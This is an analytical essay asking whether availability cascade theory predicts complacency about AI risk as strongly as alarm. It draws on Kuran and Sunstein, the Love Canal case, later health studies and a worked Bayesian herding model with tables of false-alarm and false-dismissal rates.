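# Does cascade theory predict dismissal of AI risk as strongly as alarm about it?

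## The theory of availability cascades and three meanings of symmetry

An availability cascade is a self-reinforcing process in which a belief spreads because people hear it more and more often, take its popularity as a sign that it is true, and find it increasingly awkward to disagree. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named the process in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). They wanted to explain why Americans sometimes demand expensive protection against small dangers while paying little attention to much larger ones. Their three main cases are scares they judged out of proportion: chemical waste at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York; Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples; and the 1996 crash of TWA flight 800, which was rumoured to be the work of terrorists.

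Cases like these make it easy to use the theory to explain alarm away. In *Availability Cascades*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calls the theory the most important idea he has come across in 20 years. Above his summary, he quotes the journalist H. L. Mencken on politicians who frighten the public with "hobgoblins, most of them imaginary".

A person who doubts that artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous can also argue that people are worried because other people are worried. But the definition of a cascade is not limited to fear. If people can copy one another's alarm, they can presumably copy one another's calm, and the doubter's own opinion may have spread the same way. The strength of this reply depends on how the mechanisms work and on what it means to call them symmetrical.

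### How a belief spreads

The theory starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. People tend to overestimate how common a disease is if several of their friends have it, and to underestimate it if they know nobody who does. They also overestimate deaths from accidents and electrocution, which make the news, and underestimate deaths from strokes and asthma, which mostly do not. In *Precautions against What?*, Sunstein (2005) later pointed out that precautionary policies carry risks of their own, so nobody can be cautious about everything at once, and availability often determines which risks people guard against.

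Psychologists usually study the availability heuristic by questioning people individually. Outside the laboratory, people get their examples from neighbours, newspapers and television, and each person who passes on a worry makes it a little easier for the next person to recall. Kuran and Sunstein built their theory on this loop. A cascade begins when some people's reactions change what others think or say. If millions of people see the same plane crash on the news and each separately concludes that flying is dangerous, they have all used the heuristic, but there is no cascade because nobody has influenced anybody else.

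In an informational cascade, people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it, and so stop adding evidence of their own. Kuran and Sunstein illustrate this with five people who consider whether an abandoned waste dump is dangerous. Ames signals that he believes it is. Barr would otherwise have had major reservations, but he believes it because Ames appears to. Cotton would have dismissed the idea as silly, but he takes it seriously because Ames and Barr both accept it. Douglas sees three alarmed people and agrees without further thought. Entin finds that all his friends believe it and joins them because he thinks they cannot all be wrong. All five now hold the belief, but at most one has looked into it, so Entin is relying on one opinion when he thinks he is relying on four.

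Everyone in this chain may be acting reasonably, because testing soil is expensive and a person who knows little about a subject often does well to follow people who may know more. A cascade requires that most people have little reliable information of their own and that they differ in how readily they respond to others. If everyone responded equally readily, they would all change their minds at once, and there would be no chain. People's responses also depend on whom they trust. A denial from a chemical industry association may make listeners more suspicious, since they know it has a stake in the matter. Because people trust different sources, a belief can spread through one group but not beyond it, and opposite cascades can occur in two groups at the same time. A small shock can sometimes overturn the final consensus, since so little information supports it.

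In a reputational cascade, by contrast, people voice a belief to win approval or avoid censure, whatever they privately think. Kuran and Sunstein call misrepresenting one's beliefs in public knowledge falsification. It includes outright lying, but also milder acts such as keeping quiet about a doubt or presenting mild concern as dread. After the crash of TWA 800, by their account, there were signs that the responsible officials did not believe terrorists had brought the plane down, but they spoke as if they took the rumours seriously because a denial would have seemed callous or reckless. Within months the government had adopted new airport security measures at an estimated direct cost to taxpayers of $400 million a year.

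People who doubt privately but agree publicly make both kinds of cascade stronger. Suppose A and B sincerely think a dump is dangerous. C is unconvinced but says he agrees, so as not to look stupid or heartless. D hears three alarmed voices, doesn't know that C is pretending, and becomes sincerely alarmed, though she would have felt safe had she heard what C really thought. Kuran and Sunstein write that every availability cascade is accompanied by an "unavailability cascade," in which doubts become harder to come across. As dissenters fall silent, the remaining ones meet fewer people who share their doubts, begin to wonder what they have missed, and may in time stop doubting.

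Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists who understand how cascades work and try to start ones that serve their cause by fixing attention on chosen incidents. For example, environmental groups publicise oil spills, and companies that want limits on damages awards publicise the most extravagant verdicts. Availability entrepreneurs may work in government, the press, business or a charity, or independently from home. The term doesn't imply bad faith. Many of these activists believe what they say, partly because they spend their days among people who believe it too.

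An availability cascade usually combines learning from others, concern for reputation and growing ease of recall. An alarm cascade moves people towards believing that a danger is serious, and a complacency cascade moves them towards believing that it is negligible. When a cascade leaves a widespread mistaken belief about a risk, that belief is called an availability error.

### Love Canal

Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste into an abandoned canal in Niagara Falls. It covered the waste with dirt and sold the land to the local school board for one dollar. A school and a playground replaced the canal, and more than 200 houses went up around them. In 1976, after several unusually wet years, the canal overflowed. State officials identified it as a major source of an insecticide in Lake Ontario fish, and local reporters began to write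 about burned children, black sludge and nauseating smells. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in basements near the dump. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed the finding in early 1978 but said the levels were not threatening.

The reassurance had little effect. In June 1978 Lois Gibbs, a housewife who lived nearby, noticed the newspaper stories. She organised a petition, went door to door, and became president of the homeowners' association. In early August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and sought to move pregnant women and children under two, which led the remaining residents to ask why their health mattered less. Governor Hugh Carey, in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families, and President Jimmy Carter declared a federal emergency. Within days, scientists who had re-examined the evidence were signalling that people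 had exaggerated the danger. Some officials toned down their statements, but the residents' fears grew. In May 1980 the *New York Times* ran a front-page story on a leaked study that reported chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents, though reviewers later discredited it. The same month, a group of residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families.

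Kuran and Sunstein's account of the case illustrates every part of the theory. The images were easy to recall, and in early 1980 they were on network news almost every day. One resident sobbed on national television about the poisons in her neighbourhood. Like nearly everyone else, she relied on her neighbours and the press, and she had analysed no samples. Anyone who questioned the alarming data risked being accused of abetting a cover-up, and most officials either agreed in public or kept quiet. Gibbs was the availability entrepreneur. She and her neighbours decided to carry two coffins, one child-sized and one adult-sized, to the state capitol, which she later described as a way of staying in the news.

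Grist's *Love Canal, First Superfund Site, Declared Clean* reports that the cleanup took 21 years and cost $400 million. The publicity was also largely responsible for the passage of Superfund, the 1980 law for cleaning up abandoned waste sites. Congress set aside $1.6 billion for the law's first five years and had allocated $13.6 billion by 1994. Kuran and Sunstein thought most of this money was misspent. They wrote that nobody had proved the canal ever posed a significant risk to anyone, and follow-up studies by the state's Department of Health had found no abnormal health trends among the residents.

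That last statement is too strong, given later work by the same department. In *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents*, Austin and colleagues (2011) examined 1,799 births to women who had lived in the area. Babies born there before the relocation were more likely to be premature than others in the state, a statistically significant difference, and the ratio of boys to girls was lower among children conceived there. There is also little doubt that chemicals reached people. Austin and colleagues report that researchers tested stored blood from former residents for eight chemicals, detected three of them in most participants, and found higher levels of two of the three in those who had lived closest to the canal.

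The results for death and cancer are closer to the 1999 account. *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008) followed 6,181 people from 1979 to 1996 and found no overall excess of deaths. Deaths from heart attacks were 39 per cent above the number expected from rates in the rest of the state, excluding New York City, but no higher than in the surrounding county, so the cause may be regional. Deaths from injury, including suicides and car accidents, were 41 per cent above the expected number. With so many comparisons, some of these differences may be due to chance, and the study could not rule out toxic effects or psychological stress. If stress was the cause, the scare and the upheaval themselves caused some of the harm. *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2009) counted 304 cancers, slightly fewer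 than expected. Bladder and kidney cancers were more than 40 per cent above the expected number, but there were too few cases to rule out chance.

All these studies share two weaknesses that would tend to hide harm. The researchers had to estimate exposure from where people had lived, and most of the former residents were still fairly young in 1996. For such reasons Clapp (2009), in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished*, thought the full account of the health effects was still to come. The EPA declared the cleanup complete and took the site off the Superfund list (EPA, 2004), and it still monitors the groundwater. Simone (2026), in *Niagara Falls family says property tests show chemicals*, reported a family's claim in September that the chemicals on their land are consistent with those at Love Canal. In November the state listed a house on 99th Street as a potential hazardous site and promised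 to investigate, according to Heid (2026) in *‘Long way to go’*, but it has established nothing so far.

On this evidence, the cascade probably exaggerated a real hazard. That makes it a less clear-cut example than the one Kuran and Sunstein offered, though they allowed for this. They wrote that a reader who thinks the science justified the response in a particular case disagrees with their reading of that case, not with their general argument. They also said they chose their cases to show regulation that followed a cascade rather than sound evidence. These cases cannot show how often cascades produce complacency, because an episode in which nobody demanded action would not have been selected.

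Love Canal would have been a cascade even if the residents had been right about everything, because the term describes how a belief spreads, and a true belief can spread from Ames to Entin as easily as a false one. Kuran and Sunstein include campaigns against smoking among their examples of cascades, and smoking does kill people. So showing that concern about AI spread by imitation does not show that the concern is mistaken, and the same is true of a lack of concern. But it does make the number of people who share the view weaker evidence for it. If Entin learns that Barr, Cotton and Douglas were all following Ames, he should stop treating their agreement as additional evidence and ask Ames what he knows.

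### Alarm, dismissal and scepticism about AI

Alarm about AI combines a forecast with a judgement. The forecast is that advanced AI systems could do severe harm on a large scale. At worst, people could permanently lose control of them, or they could cause human extinction. The judgement is that this is likely enough to call for action now. That judgement depends on a person's action threshold, the probability of danger above which they think it right to speak or act. Two people can agree on the forecast and still disagree about what to do, because one would act on a 1 per cent chance and the other only on a 30 per cent chance.

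Dismissal is the view that the danger is negligible and needs no attention. Scepticism is the view that the evidence for the danger is weaker than alarmed people claim. People often confuse the two, but a sceptic can consistently favour precautions. Suppose someone thinks a risk of 1 per cent or more justifies action. They hear an estimate of 20 per cent, find several weak steps in the argument and settle on 3 per cent. They are sceptical of the original estimate but still have reason to act. To dismiss the risk, they would also have to argue that the probability is below 1 per cent or that the threshold should be higher. Love Canal shows why this further argument matters. In 1999 it was fair to say that nobody had proved serious harm to the residents, but later figures on early births suggest it would have been a mistake to conclude that there was none.

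The distinction concerns what people believe, not how they came to believe it. A person can reach dismissal through careful work or absorb scepticism from colleagues without much thought. When concern about AI falls, the fall may be a reasoned correction, meaning that people weighed evidence and that different evidence would have prevented the change. Or it may be herding, meaning that people agree because they imitate others or fear standing out, not because they each assessed the risk. The two can look identical from the outside, since in both cases many people grow calmer at about the same time.

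### Three meanings of symmetry

Someone who calls cascade theory symmetrical between alarm and dismissal may mean only that the same mechanisms can also produce complacency. This is symmetry of direction. It holds if there are conditions in which people copy one another's calm, hide their worries for fear of ridicule, and hear so few warnings that the danger stops coming to mind. Kuran and Sunstein grant that cascades can run this way, so theirs is not only a theory of panics. This is still a modest claim, because it would be true even if cascades towards dismissal were very rare.

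Symmetry of strength is the bolder claim that complacency cascades start as often as alarm cascades, spread as far and last as long. Only facts about people can settle this, such as whether they pass on reassuring news as eagerly as frightening news, and whether they lose more standing by worrying too much or too little. The availability heuristic itself gives an obvious reason to doubt the claim, since a disaster is easier to remember than a year without one.

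Symmetry of harm concerns how much damage each kind of error does. Mistaken alarm wastes money, frightens people and delays useful things, while mistaken calm allows damage that precautions would have prevented. The more frequent error is not necessarily the more harmful one overall. If mistaken alarm were ten times as common as mistaken calm, but each case of mistaken calm did a hundred times as much damage, mistaken calm would still do ten times as much harm in total. For AI, the comparison depends heavily on the facts in dispute. If the gravest forecasts could come true, the harm from mistaken calm might be irreversible; if they could not, the main loss would come from needless restrictions.

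Cascade mechanisms can be symmetric in direction without being symmetric in strength, as cigarettes and waste dumps in the United States of the late 1970s show. The mechanisms could clearly favour complacency about smoking. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a society in which complaining about other people's smoke marks a person as prissy. Those who mind the smoke then keep quiet, and each one's silence makes the next complaint look odder. But while fear of waste dumps went from local newspapers to a federal statute within a few years, there was no comparable wave of reassurance about cigarettes. Attention to smoking stayed low, and ordinary causes such as habit, the obvious sacrifice involved in quitting and the government's subsidies to tobacco farmers may explain much of that without any cascade.

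Complacency and alarm also differ in the harm they do, and this time complacency comes out worse. Kuran and Sunstein cite estimates that tobacco was killing about 400,000 Americans a year in the 1990s, and poor diet and lack of exercise another 300,000. They thought that tax incentives and information campaigns on diet and exercise could probably have saved tens of thousands of lives a year, at much less than the cost of Superfund.

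## What Kuran and Sunstein say about neglected dangers

Most of Kuran and Sunstein's 86-page article is about scares, but a dozen or so short passages describe how a society can overlook a serious danger. Together, these passages contain nearly everything needed for a theory of complacency cascades except a well-documented case.

### How warnings fail to spread

Heavy media coverage can lead people to exaggerate a risk, but Kuran and Sunstein add that media neglect can leave people ignorant of a real danger and weaken the demand for action. In 1996, for example, American drivers hit deer about 500,000 times and 100 people died, but the media seldom mentioned these accidents. Many people who dreaded industrial waste still thought of deer as the gentle creatures in *Bambi*.

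In other cases people know of a danger but are afraid to talk about it. Kuran and Sunstein suppose, as an example, that global warming is a serious problem but that most people treat anyone who stresses this as a fanatic. Those who privately agree will play down their concern or say nothing, so it takes longer for enough of them to speak up that the rest feel safe joining in. No one can solve this problem alone, because the public would dismiss a lone speaker as another fanatic.

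The first reports of an event can also push opinion either way. If early reports of a chemical spill describe minor contamination, anyone who raises the alarm will look foolish, so people hear few warnings and feel little anxiety. If early reports describe a disaster, the same people may demand a massive cleanup, and those who know of reassuring evidence will keep it to themselves. Economists call this multiple equilibria, meaning the same facts can support more than one stable state of opinion.

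The larger group doesn't always win, since some people's disapproval is more damaging than others'. In an example from one footnote, A, B and C say they are alarmed about Love Canal, but D, a prominent newspaper columnist, says the worries are unjustified. E sides with the majority. F privately agrees with the majority, but she pretends to be calm because the columnist could damage her career. Kuran and Sunstein write that, depending on the circumstances, most people may end up dismissing a grave risk.

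Their most complete example concerns rape on a university campus. If people treat women who report rape as promiscuous whiners, many victims will not report it. The crime then seems rarer than it is, which makes other victims even less willing to come forward. In this complacency cascade, the perceived risk keeps falling although the real risk has not changed.

Almost all of these examples are hypothetical, whereas the account of Love Canal runs to about seven pages and gives names, dates and sums of money. The best real example is second-hand smoke. According to Kuran and Sunstein, few people in the mid-1970s considered it a health hazard, and those who did could not ask smokers to move without risking an angry or condescending reply. By 1999 most Americans considered it harmful, and smokers who denied this in public risked ostracism. Opinion changed in much less time than scientists had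 taken to gather the evidence. We would expect such a fast change if many people had kept quiet for fear of a rude reply, but the article cites no survey showing that they had.

Another real example comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who found that Indian widows tended to think they were healthy while widowers thought they were unhealthy, although the widowers were far healthier by medical criteria. Kuran and Sunstein believe that inaccurate ideas spread through public discourse play a key role in these misperceptions. They also mention that the widows had little experience of feeling well, which could explain much of the difference without any cascade.

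### Unavailability cascades and complacency cascades

Kuran and Sunstein use the term "unavailability cascade" for the loss of opposing voices in any availability cascade, whether the cascade spreads alarm or false calm. In a complacency cascade, the lost voices are those giving warnings. At Love Canal, they were those saying that residents were safe, so the unavailability cascade made people more afraid.

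In a footnote to their story of a Love Canal resident who gradually loses her doubts, Kuran and Sunstein write that the same process can dampen public concern about very serious dangers and discourage governments from acting. They use the term "unavailability errors" for availability errors that leave people too little concerned, and say these can account for large numbers of premature deaths.

Their story is easy to reverse. A resident thinks the dump is dangerous, and at first some of her neighbours agree. As more of them say that the authorities have it under control, she meets fewer people who share her worry and reads fewer articles that take it seriously. She starts to wonder whether she is being hysterical and stops mentioning the dump, which leaves the next worried resident with one fewer ally. This process can start without a scare about anything else.

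People can also neglect one danger because another has their attention. While Love Canal filled the news, Americans heard almost nothing about poor diet as a national problem. They may just have been thinking about something else, without having persuaded one another that their diet was harmless. This kind of neglect could end when the scare does, whereas a complacency cascade could continue because anyone who raised the subject would still expect ridicule.

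People can also fail to take precautions against a danger they have heard a lot about. In the early 1980s the American media were full of reports about AIDS and unprotected sex between men, yet late in the decade a significant share of gay men were still taking the risk. Kuran and Sunstein attribute this to sexual drives, the norms of subgroups and people's ability to rationalise what they do, among other things. Low concern about a danger therefore does not show that a complacency cascade has taken place unless there is also evidence that some people's expressions of calm made others calmer, or at least less likely to voice concern.

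### Whether the slant lies in the theory or in the cases

Much of the article's slant towards alarm comes from its choice of cases. One section is headed "Interpreting mass scares about minor risks", and in discussing TWA 800, Kuran and Sunstein write that a cascade is at work whenever some people's alarmist reactions frighten others. Their formal definition is wider and covers "this dump is harmless" as well as "this dump is deadly".

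Some of Kuran and Sunstein's assumptions favour alarm. They say that a striking event usually sets off an availability cascade, and a danger that has not yet hurt anyone provides no such event. They cite the economist W. Kip Viscusi's finding that people with conflicting information about a risk tend to focus on the most alarming part. They also think that competition for audiences leads newspapers and television stations to emphasise danger over safety. If all this is right, alarm cascades probably start more easily than complacency cascades.

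Kuran and Sunstein also list traits that make people more tolerant of a risk even when the odds of harm are the same. People worry less about a risk if it is familiar or voluntary, if they feel in control of it, if its effects come late, or if it has caused no accidents so far. That is partly why driving frightens them less than flying. The danger described in the gravest forecasts about AI is new and poorly understood, which should add to concern, but it also lies in the future and has no precedent on the same scale, which should reduce concern.

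So the core of the theory does not predict alarm more strongly than dismissal. Any bias towards alarm depends on further claims about psychology and the press, which may hold for some dangers but not others.

The slant is stronger in the article's proposed reforms. Kuran and Sunstein compare these reforms to circuit breakers and present them as a defence against cascades, which they consider a major and perhaps the leading source of scares about risk. For example, they cautiously defend laws in twelve states that let food producers sue people who knowingly spread falsehoods about the safety of perishable foods. They admit that such laws could deter warnings about real hazards and so lead to deaths, but they propose no matching penalty for people who knowingly describe a dangerous food as safe. They also want courts to strike down regulations whose costs are grossly out of proportion to their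 benefits. Courts can do this only after an agency has acted, so this would not help with a danger that nobody has tried to regulate.

Some of the other proposals could help with neglected dangers. Kuran and Sunstein cite an estimate that the American government could save 60,000 more lives a year at no additional cost, which would mean moving money towards larger risks. They want a committee in Congress to rank risks, and the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews regulations for the White House, to make sure that major risks receive attention. They favour weighing costs against benefits, and note that such analysis helped bring about limits on lead in petrol. They also propose a public website on risk that would publish both anonymous and non-anonymous surveys. A gap between the two would reveal hidden worry as well as hidden doubt.

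But the reforms conflict with Kuran and Sunstein's view that availability entrepreneurs sometimes perform a vital service by breaking the silence around a problem that many people privately recognise. A system that slows campaigns until experts have checked their claims would slow the useful campaigns too. The delay does little harm if the danger is imaginary, but many people could die if the public has been ignoring a real danger.

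### Sunstein's later work on complacency

Ten years later Sunstein returned to the subject with the economist Richard Zeckhauser. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein 2009), they wrote that the availability heuristic can push people towards action or inaction. People who can recall no relevant events suffer from an "unavailability bias" and make too little of the risk. They said that most of the literature on responses to risk stresses inaction, but they devoted their own paper to overreaction and again used Love Canal and Alar as examples.

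Their main subject is probability neglect, the tendency to react to how bad an outcome would be and ignore how likely it is. They describe an experiment in which Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid various threats. The median answer was $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. Probability had much less effect when the threat was more emotional, a painful but harmless electric shock, for which the medians were $7 and $10.

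Zeckhauser and Sunstein take this mainly as evidence that people overreact to unlikely dangers, but they accept in a footnote that people must also underreact to likely ones. Suppose the amount people pay to avoid a shock should rise in proportion to its probability. If $7 is the right price for avoiding a 1 per cent chance, then avoiding a 99 per cent chance is worth $693, and people who offer $10 are underreacting enormously. If $10 is right for the 99 per cent chance, then avoiding the 1 per cent chance is worth about 10 cents, and people who offer $7 are overreacting enormously. The experiment shows that people were insensitive to probability, but not which of these mistakes they made.

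After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, Sunstein wrote *Worst-Case Scenarios*, an article in The New Republic about why some people ignore official warnings. Some are unrealistically optimistic and think that disasters happen to others. Some dismiss a danger because they hate thinking about it. Others remember when officials told them to take precautions that proved unnecessary. Sunstein thought this was a serious problem for some people in New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina. He also wrote that complacency can be contagious when members of a group start to insist that nothing can go badly wrong.

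The point about unnecessary precautions shows that memorable examples can also make people less worried. A family that boarded up its windows and drove inland for a storm that never arrived will remember the trip and probably tell the neighbours about it. An alarm cascade that ends in embarrassment can therefore supply the examples for a later complacency cascade.

In The New Republic, Sunstein suggests reminding people of cases in which things went wrong and focusing their attention on the worst that could happen. Lois Gibbs did much the same when she carried coffins to the state capitol. This remedy is also very different from a circuit breaker. The short article has no data on how often calm spreads through a group, so it supports the idea that cascades can spread calm as well as alarm, but leaves open whether they do so as strongly.

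### Whether culture explains more than cascades do

In *Fear of Democracy*, a review of Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) argued that he had overlooked the main reason why people disagree about danger. They said he saw the public as "irrational weighers", who get the costs and benefits of a risk wrong. They instead saw people as "cultural evaluators", whose beliefs about danger reflect and reinforce their idea of a good society. On this view, someone who distrusts big business will readily believe that a factory's waste is poisonous, and someone who admires enterprise will readily doubt it. Kahan and colleagues thought this explained differences between individuals, and the intensity of political conflict over risk, better than Sunstein's account did, and that it also explained why experts disagree.

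If the cultural account is right, imitation explains less about both alarm and dismissal. People whose values support a belief should be slow to give it up when their neighbours change sides, whereas Kuran and Sunstein expected a consensus produced by a cascade to be fragile. The cultural account doesn't favour alarm over dismissal, because the same worldview can make one danger seem obvious and another absurd.

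In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) replied that culture was not a rival explanation. He argued that cultural differences arise largely because people follow the views of those around them, and because their moral and political commitments influence their judgements of fact. If so, a cultural group that agrees about a danger may simply have had its own cascade. He and Kuran had already imagined this in 1999, with one group agreeing that global warming was a fraud and another that all pesticides were a grave hazard. Sunstein used "misfearing" for both fear without significant danger and neglect of serious risks.

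Kahan and Slovic disagreed more sharply with Sunstein about what governments should do. Sunstein held that democracies respond to people's values but not to their errors. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006), Kahan and Slovic replied that worldviews pervade experts' judgements as well as the public's, and that anyone truly committed to democracy cannot dismiss popular beliefs about risk as merely the result of limited rationality.

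This is a problem for the 1999 reforms, which depend on experts to recognise when the public is wrong. Kuran and Sunstein saw part of this problem, warning that scientists might hesitate to question widely accepted data under their own names and suggesting that reviewers could remain anonymous. Anonymity would protect reviewers from outside pressure, but their own values would still influence them. An expert panel could therefore sincerely dismiss a real danger or endorse an imaginary one.

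### Andreessen's wider use of the theory

Andreessen applies the theory to almost everything that people get excited about. He writes that the purpose of the news media, politicians, professors and charities is to start and spread availability cascades. He says that founders of new companies also try to start cascades around their products, and that he wants to start one about availability cascades. In his view, so many people are worked up about a particular topic because it happened to be in front of them when a cascade began.

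Kuran and Sunstein give chance a smaller role. They write that activists choose which dangers to stress, and that enough people must be ready to listen for a cascade to occur. They thought Americans of the 1990s were far more likely to panic about nuclear power than about sugar, because everyone could see how inconvenient giving up sugar would be. By this reasoning, people may resist a warning, whatever the evidence for the danger, because they can easily picture what they would have to give up to heed it.

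Andreessen concedes that the topic of a cascade may well be important, that many important topics never set one off, and that nobody can judge a topic's importance by whether it sets off a cascade or how large the cascade is. Anyone who accepts this cannot conclude that a danger is small just because few people are talking about it.

Yet he always asks why people are worked up and never why they are calm. His remark about founders suggests one possible reason they are calm. If a founder starts a wave of enthusiasm for a product, people will easily recall its benefits. And if every availability cascade brings an unavailability cascade with it, as Kuran and Sunstein say, people will hear less and less about the product's dangers.

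## Learning from others: whether the model favours alarm or dismissal

Kuran and Sunstein explained informational cascades with a story about five neighbours and a waste dump. Economists had already built a mathematical model of the same idea in 1992, which lets us calculate how often people who learn from one another will wrongly panic and how often they will wrongly relax. The two errors are equally likely only if people start out exactly undecided about whether to act. Otherwise the model can favour either alarm or dismissal, sometimes overwhelmingly.

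### The sequential model

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes a line of people who decide in turn whether to adopt or reject something. Each person has a private signal, which is evidence that only they can see and that is right more often than not. They also see what everyone ahead of them chose, but not the evidence behind those choices. The model assumes that people want to choose correctly, have no desire to conform for its own sake, and calculate the probabilities correctly.

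A cascade begins when someone would make the same choice whatever their own signal was. The next person learns nothing new from that choice, so they are in the same position and choose the same way. So does everyone after them, even if the first few people were wrong.

The rules of a process can allow cascades in only one direction. Bikhchandani and his co-authors gave the example of a paper that several journals have rejected. Each referee who learns of the earlier rejections is more inclined to reject it, but acceptances cannot accumulate because the first one ends the process. Similarly, if any one of several regulators could ban a product, the first ban would end the process, so only decisions not to ban it could accumulate.

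Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, reached similar results independently. In his example, 100 people choose between two neighbouring restaurants, and everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51 per cent chance of being the better one. The private signals of 99 people favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second person's signal cancels out the first person's, so she goes by the 51 per cent and also chooses A. She would have chosen A with either signal, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and does the same. All 100 eat at A, although their combined evidence makes it almost certain that B is better. One person choosing A is enough to start this cascade, while a cascade towards B would need two people in a row to choose B.

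### Three groups with the same evidence

The model can also describe people who decide in turn whether to warn others of a possible danger or stay silent. Suppose each person receives a signal, either worrying or reassuring, that is right 70 per cent of the time. The chance of a worrying signal is then 70 per cent if the danger is real and 30 per cent if it is not.

The calculations are easier with odds than with probabilities. A probability of 10 per cent means odds of 1 to 9, or 1/9. A worrying signal multiplies the odds of danger by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a reassuring signal multiplies them by 3/7. One signal of each kind therefore leaves the odds unchanged.

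In an evenly balanced group, members start out thinking the danger is 50 per cent likely and warn others if the probability rises above that. Anyone at exactly 50 per cent follows their own signal. The first person warns after a worrying signal, which raises the probability to 70 per cent, and stays silent after a reassuring one, which lowers it to 30 per cent. If the second person's signal disagrees with the first person's choice, the two cancel out, the probability returns to 50 per cent, and the second person follows their own signal. Each of the first two choices therefore reveals a signal.

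If the first two people both warn, the odds rise to 7/3 × 7/3, or 49/9. A reassuring signal lowers the third person's odds only to 7/3, a probability of 70 per cent, so they warn anyway and an alarm cascade starts. Two silences start a dismissal cascade in the same way. If the first two people disagree, their signals cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

The outcome therefore depends on the first pair of people who agree. If the danger is real, any given pair has a 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 chance of both being wrongly reassured and a 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 chance of both being rightly worried. The chance that the group wrongly dismisses the danger is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or 15.5 per cent. If there is no danger, the chance of a false alarm is the same. Bikhchandani and his co-authors let undecided people toss a coin in their version, which raises both figures to 24.7 per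 cent, because the second person sometimes copies the first by chance and the third person can't tell.

The members of a cautious group with the same signals might start out thinking the danger is only 10 per cent likely, but warn others if they put the probability above 5 per cent. This threshold would make sense if they thought missing a real danger was 19 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

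A worrying signal raises the first person's odds from 1/9 to 7/27, a probability of 20.6 per cent, so they warn. A reassuring signal lowers the odds to 1/21, or 4.5 per cent, so they stay silent. If the first person warns, a second person with a reassuring signal is back at a probability of 10 per cent. That is still above 5 per cent, so the second person warns too, and a single warning has started an alarm cascade.

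A single silence isn't enough to start a dismissal cascade. A second person with a worrying signal is also back at 10 per cent and warns, which cancels out the silence. But if the second person is silent too, the odds fall to 1/49, a probability of 2 per cent. A worrying signal then raises a third person's estimate only to 4.5 per cent, so everyone stays silent from then on.

If the danger is real, the chance of two reassuring signals in a row is 0.09. The chance of a silence followed by a warning, after which the group starts again, is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The overall chance of false dismissal is therefore 0.09/(1 − 0.21), or 11.4 per cent. If there is no danger, a mistaken worrying signal is enough for a false alarm if it comes first. The chance of that is 0.3, and the chance of starting again is still 0.21, so the overall chance of a false alarm is 0.3/0.79, or 38.0 per cent.

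A long list of false alarms does not by itself show that people overreact. Suppose the cautious group considers 1,000 possible dangers, of which 100 are real. On average it will raise the alarm about 89 of the real ones and 342 of the others, so about four in five of its alarms will be false. Its members could still defend their behaviour, because they will have missed only 11 real dangers, and they care 19 times as much about missing a real danger as about raising a false alarm.

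Finally, a demanding group also starts at 10 per cent, but its members warn only if they think the danger is more likely than not. A worrying signal raises the first person's probability to 20.6 per cent, well short of 50, so the first person stays silent with either signal. The second person learns nothing from this silence and stays silent too, as does everyone after. This group therefore never raises a false alarm, but it always dismisses a real danger.

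If the danger was real, about 70 people in a group of 100 would privately have worrying signals. If the group could combine all 100 signals, the odds of danger would typically be more than 50 trillion to one. Three worrying signals with nothing to offset them would be enough to raise the probability of danger to 58.5 per cent, but nobody in this group ever has more than one.

The demanding group meets the economists' definition of a cascade from the first person onwards, because nobody's choice depends on their private signal. But its members are not imitating anyone, since each would have stayed silent alone. Their silence becomes a complacency cascade in Kuran and Sunstein's sense only if they start to feel safe because others are silent.

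### How the prior and the threshold set the direction

The prior is the probability that people assign to a danger before they see any evidence. The cautious and demanding groups have the same prior and the same quality of evidence, and differ only in their action threshold. The table shows the results for every possible threshold when the prior is 10 per cent and signals are right 70 per cent of the time.

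| Action threshold | What starts a cascade | False dismissal if the danger is real | False alarm if there is no danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4.5% | Everyone warns from the start | 0% | 100% |
| 4.5% to 10% | One warning or two silences in a row | 11.4% | 38.0% |
| Exactly 10% | Two warnings or two silences in a row | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| 10% to 20.6% | Two warnings in a row or one silence | 38.0% | 11.4% |
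| Above 20.6% | Nobody ever warns | 100% | 0% |

The two errors are equally common when the threshold equals the prior, whether both are 50 per cent or 10 per cent. If the threshold is a little below the prior, people already lean towards warning, and one warning is enough to make everyone afterwards warn too. If it is a little above, they lean towards silence, and one person staying silent is enough to keep everyone afterwards silent. With a prior of 10 per cent, moving the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent exactly swaps the two error rates.

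Learning from others has no built-in bias towards alarm. If two groups both start out thinking the chance of an AI disaster is 10 per cent, a group whose threshold for sounding the alarm is 5 per cent will be prone to false alarms, a group whose threshold is 30 per cent will never sound it, and each could accuse the other of herding.

### When silence is hard to read

In the model, everyone sees each silence and knows that the silent person has considered the question. In reality, a person who says nothing about a danger may never have thought about it. Suppose half the members of the cautious group are not paying attention and stay silent whatever the evidence. The chance that a given person is silent is then 65 per cent if the danger is real and 85 per cent if it isn't, so each silence multiplies the odds that the danger is real by 0.65/0.85, or about 0.76. A dismissal cascade then takes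 six silences in a row to start, instead of two. A single warning from the first person still starts an alarm cascade among those who are paying attention.

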